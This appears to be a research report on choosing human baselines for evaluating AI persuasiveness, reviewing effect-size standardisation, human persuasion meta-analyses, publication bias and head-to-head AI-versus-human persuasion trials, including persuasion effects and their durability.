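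Converting Gemini 3 Pro's best result, 0.71, to standard deviations of opinion requires the correlation between people's first and last answers. If that correlation is .8, 0.71 becomes 0.45, which is about level with the average human effect of 0.43. If it is .9, 0.71 becomes 0.32, which is below the human average. This calculation is rough because it applies a formula for continuous answers to a yes-or-no result, but it shows that an evaluator could not safely declare Gemini 3 Pro too persuasive just because 0.71 is larger than 0.43.

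### Should researchers standardise at all?

Baguley argues that researchers should usually report differences in the original units instead of standardising them. Differences in the original units don't depend on how varied the participants are, and random noise in the outcome doesn't shrink them. They are also easier to understand. Most researchers know that two points on a five-point scale is a substantial shift, whereas a d of 0.25 could be a large shift in a noisy sample or a small one in a very uniform sample. The American Psychological Association, quoted in the University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?*, also usually prefers unstandardised measures when the units mean something in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day.

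Simpson criticises how governments use these numbers. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation ranks teaching methods by their average effect sizes from meta-analyses, to help schools spend £2.5 billion meant for disadvantaged pupils. Feedback to pupils ranks well, but it is also easy to study in ways that raise g, because researchers can recruit a narrow group of pupils and write a test that closely matches the lesson. Only 9 of 68 effects in two meta-analyses of feedback came from standard tests, compared with 37 of 39 in two meta-analyses of early-years programmes. According to Simpson, such a ranking may reflect which subjects allow sensitive experiments more than which methods help children most.

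Such differences may cancel out across hundreds of studies, but not if one field consistently uses narrower samples or longer tests than the other. The same applies when comparing decades of human persuasion research with a handful of recent AI trials.

Defenders of standardised effects reply that researchers often have no common unit, an argument made in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Measurements in psychology are often specific to the materials of one study, so a raw difference of 3.2 on a new questionnaire means little to other researchers. In an example from Hedges's 1981 paper, two school districts tried the same learning programme but used different achievement tests. Hedges converted the raw gains of 0.154 and 0.444 to standardised values of 0.150 and 0.348, and combined those into an estimate of 0.239.

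Standardising is useful when studies use different scales but are otherwise similar, as in Hedges's example of similar pupils taking different tests, but much less so when the people and the designs differ too. Simpson thinks that standardised effects are safe to compare only when studies share the same comparison groups, measures and range of participants, in which case raw effects would do. This is too strict, because requiring the same measures rules out cases like Hedges's.

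Researchers can also put studies on a common scale without dividing by each sample's own standard deviation. They can express every result as a percentage of the scale's range, a method discussed by Baguley and by Hopkins and Rowlands. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is 12.5% of the range, close to 12 points out of 100. This is easy to explain, but it assumes that people use a five-point scale much as they use a slider, and it doesn't make donations comparable to attitudes. For studies whose participants differ in variability, Cochrane suggests taking the standard deviation from a large outside survey. If that standard deviation is 30 points, a 12-point effect is 0.40 standard deviations in every study.

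When an AI and a human persuader have tried to move people on the same 0–100 question, the critics are right, and an evaluator should compare the changes in points. Comparing an AI with the whole human literature is harder because the studies use many different scales, so their results need some kind of standardising. But the resulting average doesn't include the studies' standard deviations, so an evaluator who wants to convert 0.43 into points has to supply one. With a standard deviation of 20, it is 8.6 points, and with 30, it is 12.9. The chatbot's effect of 12 points is larger than 8.6 but smaller than 12.9.

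### Small, medium and large

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.20 small, 0.50 medium and 0.80 large. These labels mean little by themselves, because the label an effect gets depends on the standardiser. In the running example, the same 12 points can be small (0.40), medium (0.60) or large (0.89). The label "large" is therefore not enough reason to set a threshold for AI persuasion at 0.80.

Even with a suitable standardiser, labels such as "small" and "large" would not measure danger. Cohen developed standardised effects to help psychologists work out whether their studies had enough participants to detect an effect. A larger d means the two groups' answers overlap less. At 0.20, a randomly chosen person from the persuaded group has a 56% chance of scoring higher than one from the control group. At 0.80, the chance is 71%. Neither percentage depends on what the question was about or what people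 did afterwards. Hopkins and Rowlands warn that the usual cut-offs do not mark clinically important differences in medicine, and Baguley advises against using these "canned" labels at all.

In a close referendum, even a small effect could matter. Suppose voters' support follows a bell curve and 49% are in favour. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations across the electorate, a quarter of what Cohen called small, would raise that to 51% and change the result. But a chatbot could have a large effect on whether people think guests should take off their shoes without regulators needing to know.

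## What do meta-analyses of human persuasion measure, and how sound are their averages?

In the running example, the chatbot's effect of 12 points, or 0.40 standard deviations, is slightly below the human reference of 0.43, which comes from an average correlation of .21 across communication research. But many of the studies in that average did not measure how much one person can influence another by trying to persuade them. Other meta-analyses come closer to measuring this, and their averages range from roughly zero to 0.39.

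### One message against another

Persuasion researchers often want to help people write better messages, so they compare two versions of the same message. A health agency that has already decided to run a campaign, for example, needs to know whether to tell a patient's story or give the statistics, so researchers show each version to a different group of participants. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of such choices, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median of the 30 averages was a correlation of .10, or a difference of 0.20 standard deviations between versions.

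Several of these choices hardly matter on average, such as whether a message covers both sides of the argument or only one (−.002), and whether it describes what people gain by following the advice or what they lose by ignoring it (.016). Giving more evidence helps (.225). The largest average, .287, is for a sales technique called disrupt-then-reframe, in which the seller says something briefly confusing, such as a price in pennies, and then gives a reason to buy. O'Keefe and Hoeken also checked 214 combinations of two conditions that might be expected to produce larger effects, such as satirical humour and an audience that doesn't care much about the topic. The median effect was only .06.

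O'Keefe and Hoeken caution that small effects in these studies don't mean the messages are weak, because the studies measure the difference between two messages. Suppose a story raises agreement by 12 points and a plain argument raises it by 10. Both messages work well, but a study that compares them reports an effect of 2 points, or 0.07 if the standard deviation is 30. The chatbot's 0.40 is the full effect of a conversation. An evaluator therefore can't compare it with 0.20, the typical gap between two ways of writing a message, and conclude that the chatbot is twice as persuasive as people.

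### Correlations of every kind

The .21 comes from a review in which Rains and colleagues set out to describe communication research as a whole. That field includes persuasion, but also questions such as which viewers enjoy violent films. A researcher can study this by correlating viewers' empathy with their enjoyment, without a persuasive message or a control group. Even after conversion to a standardised difference, such a correlation doesn't measure how persuasive anyone is.

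O'Keefe and Hoeken compare their own result with a median of .13 from this review, which converts to 0.26. If the evaluator uses this figure, which is the closest to persuasion, instead of the overall average, the human reference drops by 40% and the chatbot's 0.40 goes from just below it to well above it. Even 0.26 is a poor match for the chatbot's figure, because it still mostly reflects comparisons between one message and another.

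### A message against no message

The chatbot's control group had a neutral chat, so a fair human baseline must also come from studies that compare persuasion with no persuasion. Researchers have pooled such studies of stories, frightening messages and political advertisements.

*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 63 comparisons between people who watched or listened to a drama and people who got nothing or something unrelated. The dramas ranged from radio programmes against domestic violence to *The Hunger Games*. On average, they moved people by 0.24 standard deviations in the expected direction (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.33). The effect was 0.28 for attitudes and 0.21 for behaviour. These averages are probably a little too high because, when it was unclear which way a drama should move people, the team recorded the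 size of the effect and ignored its direction. Chance differences in those cases could therefore only raise the average.

Stories also show how much depends on the comparator. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, compared people who had met a story with people who had not, and found correlations of .17 for beliefs and .19 for attitudes. These convert to 0.35 and 0.39. In the studies that O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed, the comparison group received a message without a story, and the average was .067, or 0.13. The apparent effect of telling a story is therefore more than two and a half times as large when the other group hears nothing relevant. (Rahmani and colleagues put the advantage of stories over other messages higher, at 0.23, but they had only 14 comparisons, and their confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.60.)

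*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with 27,372 participants to measure the effect of frightening messages. A typical message told women that one in fourteen would develop breast cancer and added, "You also run that risk!" The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined was 0.29. The team compared people who saw these messages with a group that saw no message if the study had one, a group that saw a neutral message if it didn't, and otherwise a group that saw a less frightening message. The effect compared with no message may well be larger than 0.29, because the average includes comparisons with less frightening messages, and strong threats were only about 0.20 more effective than weak ones in O'Keefe and Hoeken's data.

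Political advertisements have much smaller effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each experiment, some participants watched a current campaign ad and others watched an ad for car insurance. The campaign ads moved opinions of the candidate by an average of 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is about 1.2% of the range. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Professionals made these ads for one of the most expensive campaigns in the world, so poor quality is unlikely to explain the small effects.

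### Persuasion in the field

Real campaigns have to persuade people who are busy and have heard the other side. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in US elections. When campaigns contacted voters in the two months before a general election, the average effect on candidate choice was 0.13 percentage points (confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter won over for every 800 contacted.

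The two researchers then added nine studies of their own with a canvassing organisation. Most of these closely resemble the chatbot experiment. Voters first completed an online survey with dozens of questions on various subjects. Later a canvasser had either a persuasive conversation or an unrelated one with them at the door, and then the voters answered another survey. In the experiments that measured effects close to the 2016 election, the average was −0.005 standard deviations.

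In a 2015 primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points, so poor canvassing does not fully explain its results in general elections. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election learn most of what they want to know from the party label and have already learned the rest from the news. Candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters cannot use the label to choose between them. Referendums on a tax or a sentencing law have no party label either, and campaign contact had an average effect of 3.2 points in votes of that kind. Timing also matters. Canvassers in Ohio increased support for a Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations in late summer, but the effect on those voters had vanished by election day.

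Later work is consistent with the finding on general elections. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned digital ads that voters saw more than 1.1 million times, and estimated a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

Canvassers have had more lasting success reducing prejudice. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) sent 56 canvassers to talk with voters in South Florida for about ten minutes, and the voters were still less prejudiced against transgender people three months later. In 2020 the same researchers published three more experiments, with 6,869 voters, in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*. In one of them, arguments about immigration had no effect on their own, but there was an effect of 0.08 that lasted at least four months when canvassers also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them.

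The table compares these results. It converts each percentage point of the vote to 0.02 standard deviations, which assumes an evenly split electorate, as Kalla and Broockman do.

| Source | What researchers compared | Outcome | Setting | Average as published | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe and Hoeken | One form of message with another | Beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour | Experiments of many kinds | *r* = .10 (median) | 0.20 |
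| Rains and colleagues | Associations of many kinds | Anything in communication research | Mixed | *r* = .21 | 0.43 |
| Braddock and Dillard | A story with no story | Beliefs; attitudes | Experiments of many kinds | *r* = .17; .19 | 0.35; 0.39 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | A frightening message with none, a neutral one or a milder one | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | Laboratory and field | *d* = 0.29 | 0.29 |
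| Rahmani and colleagues | A drama with nothing or something unrelated | All outcomes combined | Laboratory, online and field | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | The same | The same | Field only | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Coppock and colleagues | A campaign ad with a car insurance ad | Opinion of a candidate, 1 to 5 | Online survey | 0.05 scale points | Not reported |
| Coppock and colleagues | The same | Voting intention | Online survey | 0.7 percentage points | 0.01 |
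| Kalla and Broockman | Late campaign contact with none or an unrelated one | Candidate choice, general elections | Field | 0.13 percentage points | 0.00 |
| Kalla and Broockman | Campaign contact with none or an unrelated one | Vote on a ballot measure | Field | 3.2 percentage points | 0.06 |
| Broockman and Kalla's 2020 experiments | A conversation with personal stories and an unrelated one | Attitudes to immigrants | Field | *d* = 0.08 | 0.08 |

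The 0.43 in the running example is the highest value in the table, but it comes from the row least related to persuasion. The rows that compare persuasion with little or no persuasion have values from 0.00 to 0.39, all below the chatbot's 0.40.

### The studies that nobody published

These averages may be too high because of publication bias. Journals prefer statistically significant findings, and researchers often leave other results unpublished, so meta-analyses can miss them. When Kalla and Broockman asked colleagues for missing experiments, they learned of at least five with null results that nobody had written up.

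Publishing only significant results inflates the effects reported by small studies most. Suppose a message has a true effect of 0.10. With 50 people per group, a result has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction overstates the true effect at least fourfold. With 1,000 people per group, a result of 0.09 is enough. If journals print only the significant results, an average of many small studies will be several times too large, and adding more small studies will not correct it.

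Coppock and colleagues report that only four results on candidates' popularity from their 59 experiments would have survived such a filter. One ad in October worked very well, moving ratings by more than half a point on the five-point scale, while one in May and two in October seemed to backfire. Researchers could easily have built a theory about what made those four ads special, although chance was enough to explain the results.

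If there is publication bias, larger studies should report smaller effects. *Sample Sizes and Effect Sizes Are Negatively Correlated* (Levine, Asada and Carpenter, 2009) found this pattern in almost 80% of 51 meta-analyses, which covered 3,602 studies. Publication bias is the most likely reason, but small studies may also have larger effects because they can use more intensive persuasion. A researcher can give each of 40 participants an hour of personal attention, but would probably send a leaflet to 4,000.

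A more direct test is to repeat the research in a way that rules out selective publication. In a preregistered replication, researchers publish their plan before they collect any data and report the result whatever it is. *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Preregistered Multiple-Laboratory Replication Projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) covers 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis and a large replication of this kind. The meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the replications on average, and the two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15.

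If the same ratio held for persuasion, the effect of frightening messages would shrink from 0.29 to about 0.10. But the ratio may not carry over, because few of the 15 effects concerned persuasion and laboratories tend to team up to replicate findings that somebody already doubts. A replication also tests one version of an experiment, whereas a meta-analysis averages over many versions, some of which may work better.

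Research on nudges is closer to persuasion. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option, for example by sending a reminder letter or by enrolling people in a pension unless they object. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43, which happens to match the human reference in the running example. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalyzed the same data with statistical models that estimate how many null results are missing, and found a corrected average of 0.04, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. Effects also varied a good deal, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does almost nothing.

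Such corrections depend on assumptions about how journals select results. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) provides evidence that doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it covers all the trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments. Across these 126 trials of 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

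The government figure helps settle the dispute. The increase of 1.4 points was 8% of the control group's rate, so that rate was about 17.5%, and the usual conversion for odds ratios gives an effect of about 0.05. This is close to the 0.04 that Maier and colleagues estimated and far below 0.43. It is still clearly greater than zero, so "no evidence for nudging" goes too far. Not every nudge is persuasion, since a pension default works on people who never read the letter. But reminder letters and emails are messages, and researchers publish studies of them in the same journals under the same incentives.

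The meta-analyses of stories and frightening messages seem less biased than the one of nudges. Neither Rahmani and colleagues nor Tannenbaum and colleagues found a tendency for imprecise studies to report larger effects. Such checks can miss bias, especially when studies vary for other reasons, so the averages of 0.24 and 0.29 may still be too high, but there is no clear sign that they are ten times too high, as the average for nudges seems to be.

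In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019), independent teams avoided the problem by coordinating seven trials in six countries and committing to a joint analysis before anyone had seen the data. Information about politicians' performance had no overall effect on how people voted. A similar set of trials on persuasive messages in general would be the best source for a human baseline, but nobody has run one.

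Inflated human averages make a threshold based on them too lenient. If the true human effect is 0.10 but the published average is 0.30, a developer whose model has an effect of 0.30 can report that it is "no more persuasive than people" when it is three times as persuasive. Recent AI trials with thousands of participants are much less prone to this inflation, so it doesn't cancel out when human and AI effects are compared.

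### How much effects vary between studies

Even an unbiased average would hide differences between messages. Heterogeneity is variation in effects between studies beyond what chance produces. *Unresolved heterogeneity in meta-analysis (2020)* examined meta-analyses in four leading communication journals and found unexplained heterogeneity throughout. It criticises researchers in the field for focusing on averages and neglecting the distribution of individual results.

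A confidence interval doesn't describe this variation. It gives a plausible range for the average, and it narrows as studies accumulate, however different they are. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study is likely to fall. The usual formula is

*M* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

where *M* is the average effect, SE is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between studies. The multiplier *t* is about 2 for a 95% interval when there are many studies.

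For the 59 experiments on political ads, *M* was 0.049 scale points, SE was 0.020 and τ was 0.07. √(SE² + τ²) is 0.073, so the prediction interval is 0.049 ± 0.146, or from −0.10 to 0.19. (The confidence interval is only 0.01 to 0.09.) A new campaign ad could plausibly backfire slightly or work four times as well as the average. Even the top of the prediction interval is less than 5% of the scale, whereas the chatbot moved people by 12%. Political ads almost always have small effects, at least in a presidential race.

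Frightening messages are quite different. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that about 85% of the variation in their results was real rather than due to chance. As O'Keefe and Hoeken point out, this percentage doesn't measure how large the variation is, but we can estimate that roughly from the sample sizes. The average sample had 110 people, so chance alone produces a variance of about 4/110, or 0.036. If that is 15% of the total, the real variance is about 0.21 and its square root, τ, is about 0.46. The prediction interval then runs from about −0.6 to 1.2.

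Some frightening messages therefore probably make people less likely to follow the advice, and others work several times better than average. If true effects follow a bell curve, about 40% of such studies have an effect larger than the chatbot's 0.40. The chatbot's effect is larger than that of the average frightening message, but well within the range people have already achieved with leaflets or films about disease.

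Some of the variation has known causes. For example, frightening messages had an average effect of 0.43 when they also assured people that they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when they didn't. But most of the variation is unexplained. For 28 of the 30 message choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the form that works better on average could easily do worse the next time. Specifying the audience or the type of message hardly narrowed the intervals.

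This matters for a threshold because an evaluator usually tests one model on a few topics, so the result resembles a single new study. Comparing it only with the human average ignores how much human results vary. If an AI's true effect were drawn at random from the human distribution, it would exceed the human average about half the time. A result above the prediction interval would be much stronger evidence that the AI can do something people can't.

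### Which number is the human baseline?

A baseline range of about 0.1 to 0.3 is defensible, though a single number is not, for one common situation, in which people receive one message or have one conversation about something they haven't firmly made up their minds on, and answer questions soon afterwards. The upper end is based on the published averages for stories and frightening messages. The lower end is about 0.1 because those averages may be inflated and because dramas in field experiments had an effect of only 0.11. Braddock and Dillard's older values of 0.35 and 0.39 are above this range, but the newer review of dramas had nearly three times as many participants.

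If the standard deviation is 30 points on a 0–100 scale, effect sizes of 0.1 to 0.3 equal 3 to 9 points. The effects of human persuaders in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues fall within that range, at 4.7 points for ordinary online workers and 8.3 for champion debaters. This agreement is encouraging because the range comes from decades of posters, films and radio plays, while the study used text chats about UK policy, but it may be partly luck.

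For candidate choice late in a general election, the human baseline is close to zero, so an AI that reliably moved voters by even two percentage points would be remarkable. Using a range of 0.1 to 0.3 as the baseline would miss this. There is also little research on the persuaders who worry regulators most. Campaign ads and health warnings are brief and come from strangers, whereas someone running a romance scam may write to a victim every day for months, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment to measure how well this works.

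Developers can choose which human figure to use as the baseline, which also weakens what seemed to be the best argument for using the literature, that a published figure is fixed before the test. From the table's eleven rows, a developer whose model scores 0.40 can cite 0.43 to pass it or 0.24 to fail it, and both are genuine published figures. Using a published figure prevents this only if the developer names the figure in advance and explains why its comparison, outcome and setting match the planned test.

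## What happens when AI and human persuaders are tested in the same experiment?

In a head-to-head trial, the evaluator doesn't have to choose a human effect size from the literature for comparison. Researchers randomly assign participants from one pool to an AI or a human persuader, then ask everyone the same question. Because the topic, answer scale and kind of participant are the same for both groups, the difference between them directly shows which persuader did better. AI and human persuaders did roughly equally well on average in the early trials, but the AI did clearly better in the largest recent one.

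### A draw, on average

Hölbling and colleagues found no significant average difference in persuasiveness between large language models and people. They searched five databases in May 2025 for experiments that compared the two, and seven studies qualified out of 112 records. Those studies included 12 comparisons with 17,422 participants, and the average effect was g = 0.02 in the AI's favour (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093). An earlier version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, pooled eight studies with 20,184 participants and also found no significant difference.

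Like the averages for one message against another, this g measures a difference, in this case between an AI and a human persuader, and not the full effect of either. With a standard deviation of 30 points, g would be 0.02 if the AI raised agreement by 12.6 points and the person by 12, but also if they raised it by 1.6 and 1. The result therefore shows only that language models persuaded about as well as the people in those seven studies.

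The results behind this average also vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation to real differences between the comparisons. Combined with the sample sizes, this implies that the true AI–human gap has a standard deviation of about 0.10 across comparisons, which gives a prediction interval from about −0.21 to 0.26. On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 30, a new trial could plausibly find the AI 6 points behind the humans or 8 points ahead.

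Part of the reason is that the trials had little in common. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven comparisons used a single written message and five used a conversation. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a written-message study in which participants read essays for policies such as a smoking ban or a carbon tax, and it reports similar effects whether a person or an AI wrote them. In one conversation study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people held short debates with another person or with GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, the odds of higher agreement afterwards were 81% higher than with a human, which converts to a standardized effect size of about 0.33. In two other comparisons, participants only judged how effective a vaccination message seemed, which isn't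 the usual measure of persuasion.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the spread by model, format and topic. None of these made a significant difference alone, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation. However, the analysis estimates six coefficients from only 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted, meaning that it fits chance features of these results and would fail on new ones. This warning deserves more weight than the 82%. One coefficient implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4 by 0.22, other things being equal. For a live conversation with Claude during a quiz, the coefficients add up to −0.07, a slight advantage for humans, but the only study of that kind in the pool found that Claude clearly beat its human rivals.

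A much larger, earlier meta-analysis, Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (2023), also found that AI was as persuasive as humans overall, though less effective at changing what people intended to do. It combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, but it defined AI far more broadly. CityU, the Hong Kong university where Huang works, lists chatbots, robot journalists, recommendation systems and AI doctors among the examples. CityU explains some of the results by saying that people trust machines to be accurate and objective, which concerns how people react to the idea of a machine more than how well a machine argues. The paper appeared in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT, so few of its experiments can have involved anything like a current language model. It therefore adds very little to the seven studies on whether a language model is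 too persuasive.

### Paying people to persuade

An AI may look more persuasive than it is when the human persuaders it is compared with have no reason to try. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by paying human persuaders when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for. The quiz had ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and participants earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a human or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

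Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human, a gap of 7.6 percentage points (confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). Someone who ignored the persuader would still have chosen it about half the time, because that answer was assigned at random. Persuasion therefore accounts for about 17.5 points with Claude and 10 with humans. Claude was also better at misleading people. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with Claude, so the drop was nearly twice as large with Claude.

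The 7.6-point gap has no single standardised value. The share of persuaded answers per quiz taker, averaged over ten questions, had a standard deviation of about 20 points, which gives an effect size of 0.38. Treating each answer as a separate yes-or-no outcome and converting the odds ratio gives 0.18. Even when a trial tests humans and AI together, anyone pooling its result with others still has to choose how to standardise it.

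Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank as the test went on, so the lead a developer reports would depend on the test's length. Claude was about 13 points ahead on the first question, but lost about one point per question and was roughly 4 points ahead by the tenth. The human persuaders did as well at the end as at the beginning. One likely reason is that people noticed when Claude misled them. After Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident of the right one, Claude's success rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

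Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek v3, and found no significant overall advantage over humans, although DeepSeek was better at arguing for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the first because the second experiment had no human persuaders. The researchers instead compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, on the two kinds of question used in both experiments. Because participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human, a difference between the two groups of quiz takers could hide or exaggerate a difference between the persuaders.

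Payment motivated the human persuaders but didn't make them more skilled. They were ordinary online participants who wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Political consultants are a more demanding comparison. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) showed 4,955 Americans messages written by either consultants or GPT-4 about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and by about 2.4 when arguing against one. The advantage came from right-leaning messages. GPT-4 was 4.1 points ahead when arguing that elections are rigged, but did not differ significantly from the consultants when arguing that they are not. Participants read finished texts, so the consultants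 couldn't answer their objections.

### Debaters and canvassers against frontier models

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues combined the strengths of these designs: live conversation, skilled humans and large rewards. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the first three concerned UK policy. All four had a control group who chatted about something neutral, so the researchers could measure how far each persuader moved people as well as the gap between them. This makes the study unusually useful for setting a threshold. The AI persuaders included ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 and two versions of Claude Opus. The researchers told them to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

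The human persuaders fell into five classes. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised on about five real participants and competed for bonuses of £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 debaters also received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, look through their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. They received the issues a week in advance.

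| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Ordinary online participants | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Research and live practice | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same, plus the coaching tool | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Career experience and a week with the issues | 5.9 |

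(The AI's average effect of 13.9 points and the debaters' 8.3, both mentioned earlier, seem to imply a lead of 5.6 over the debaters. But 13.9 averages two experiments, and the AI's effect was about a point smaller in the one where it faced debaters without coaching.)

With a standard deviation of 30 points, these leads are 0.14 to 0.27 standard deviations. The prediction interval from the older trials ended at 0.26, so the new results are at the upper end of the range expected from those trials. The old and new results conflict much less than the summaries "no difference" and "AI beats champion debaters" suggest.

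Selection and practice helped people a good deal, as the AI's lead over debaters was little more than half its lead over random laypeople. But individuals of the same class differed little, and no individual persuader outperformed the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect any variation in ability among the uncoached debaters, so they used a standard deviation of 0.7 points, estimated from all the classes together. On that assumption, a debater three standard deviations above average would move people by 10.4 points, still well short of the AI. Recruiting more debaters to find an exceptional one would probably not have changed the result.

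### Why the AI was ahead

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. Over a typical six-turn conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,760 words and the debater roughly 320.

To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers limited some AI persuaders to about the length and speed of a debater. The constrained AI's effect was 4.2 points smaller than the unconstrained AI's. The coached debaters' effect was 4.1 points smaller, so they and the constrained AI were about equally persuasive. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and participants felt they had learned less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of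 claims, the researchers could no longer detect an AI advantage over humans.

The tie is strong evidence that length and speed together account for the lead, because participants were randomly assigned to the fast or the slow AI. It is less certain that the number of claims explains it. Nobody varied the number of claims while holding length and speed constant, and longer messages differ in other ways, such as giving the reader less chance to object. Liu and colleagues point instead to Claude's use of words like "completely" and "totally" in the quiz. In the policy conversations, the AI used fewer such words than humans did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead. Perhaps confidence matters most when people choose between two trivia answers, while information matters most when they have to think about a policy.

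The result also depends on the rules of the chat. To keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, the platform disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Real campaigners can paste in prepared text. A trial that allowed this might find a smaller gap between AI and human persuaders, although prepared text would still not respond to what the other person had just written.

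In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI outperformed them by 6.0 points. This weighs against the common objection that a contest over facts favors the AI because people persuade through warmth.

### Raising money

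In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so its people knew how to raise money for it. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6.

Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who gave also gave more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

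Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the AI had instructions based on an earlier experiment about what moves people to act, while the canvassers had to adapt skills from spoken conversation to text chat. The trial shows that a well-instructed AI raises more than professional fundraisers who are typing, but not who would raise more on a doorstep.

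### Up to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. When participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations and decided again how much to give, the effects of both the AI and the human persuaders on donations had disappeared.

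An effect of 1.9 points is small, about 0.06 standard deviations, but not much smaller than the lasting effect of 0.08 from Broockman and Kalla's conversations about immigration. It is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, since few people will remember after ten months which answer the researchers seemed to want. The follow-up was not preregistered, but the share of people who returned was similar for AI and human persuaders, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points.

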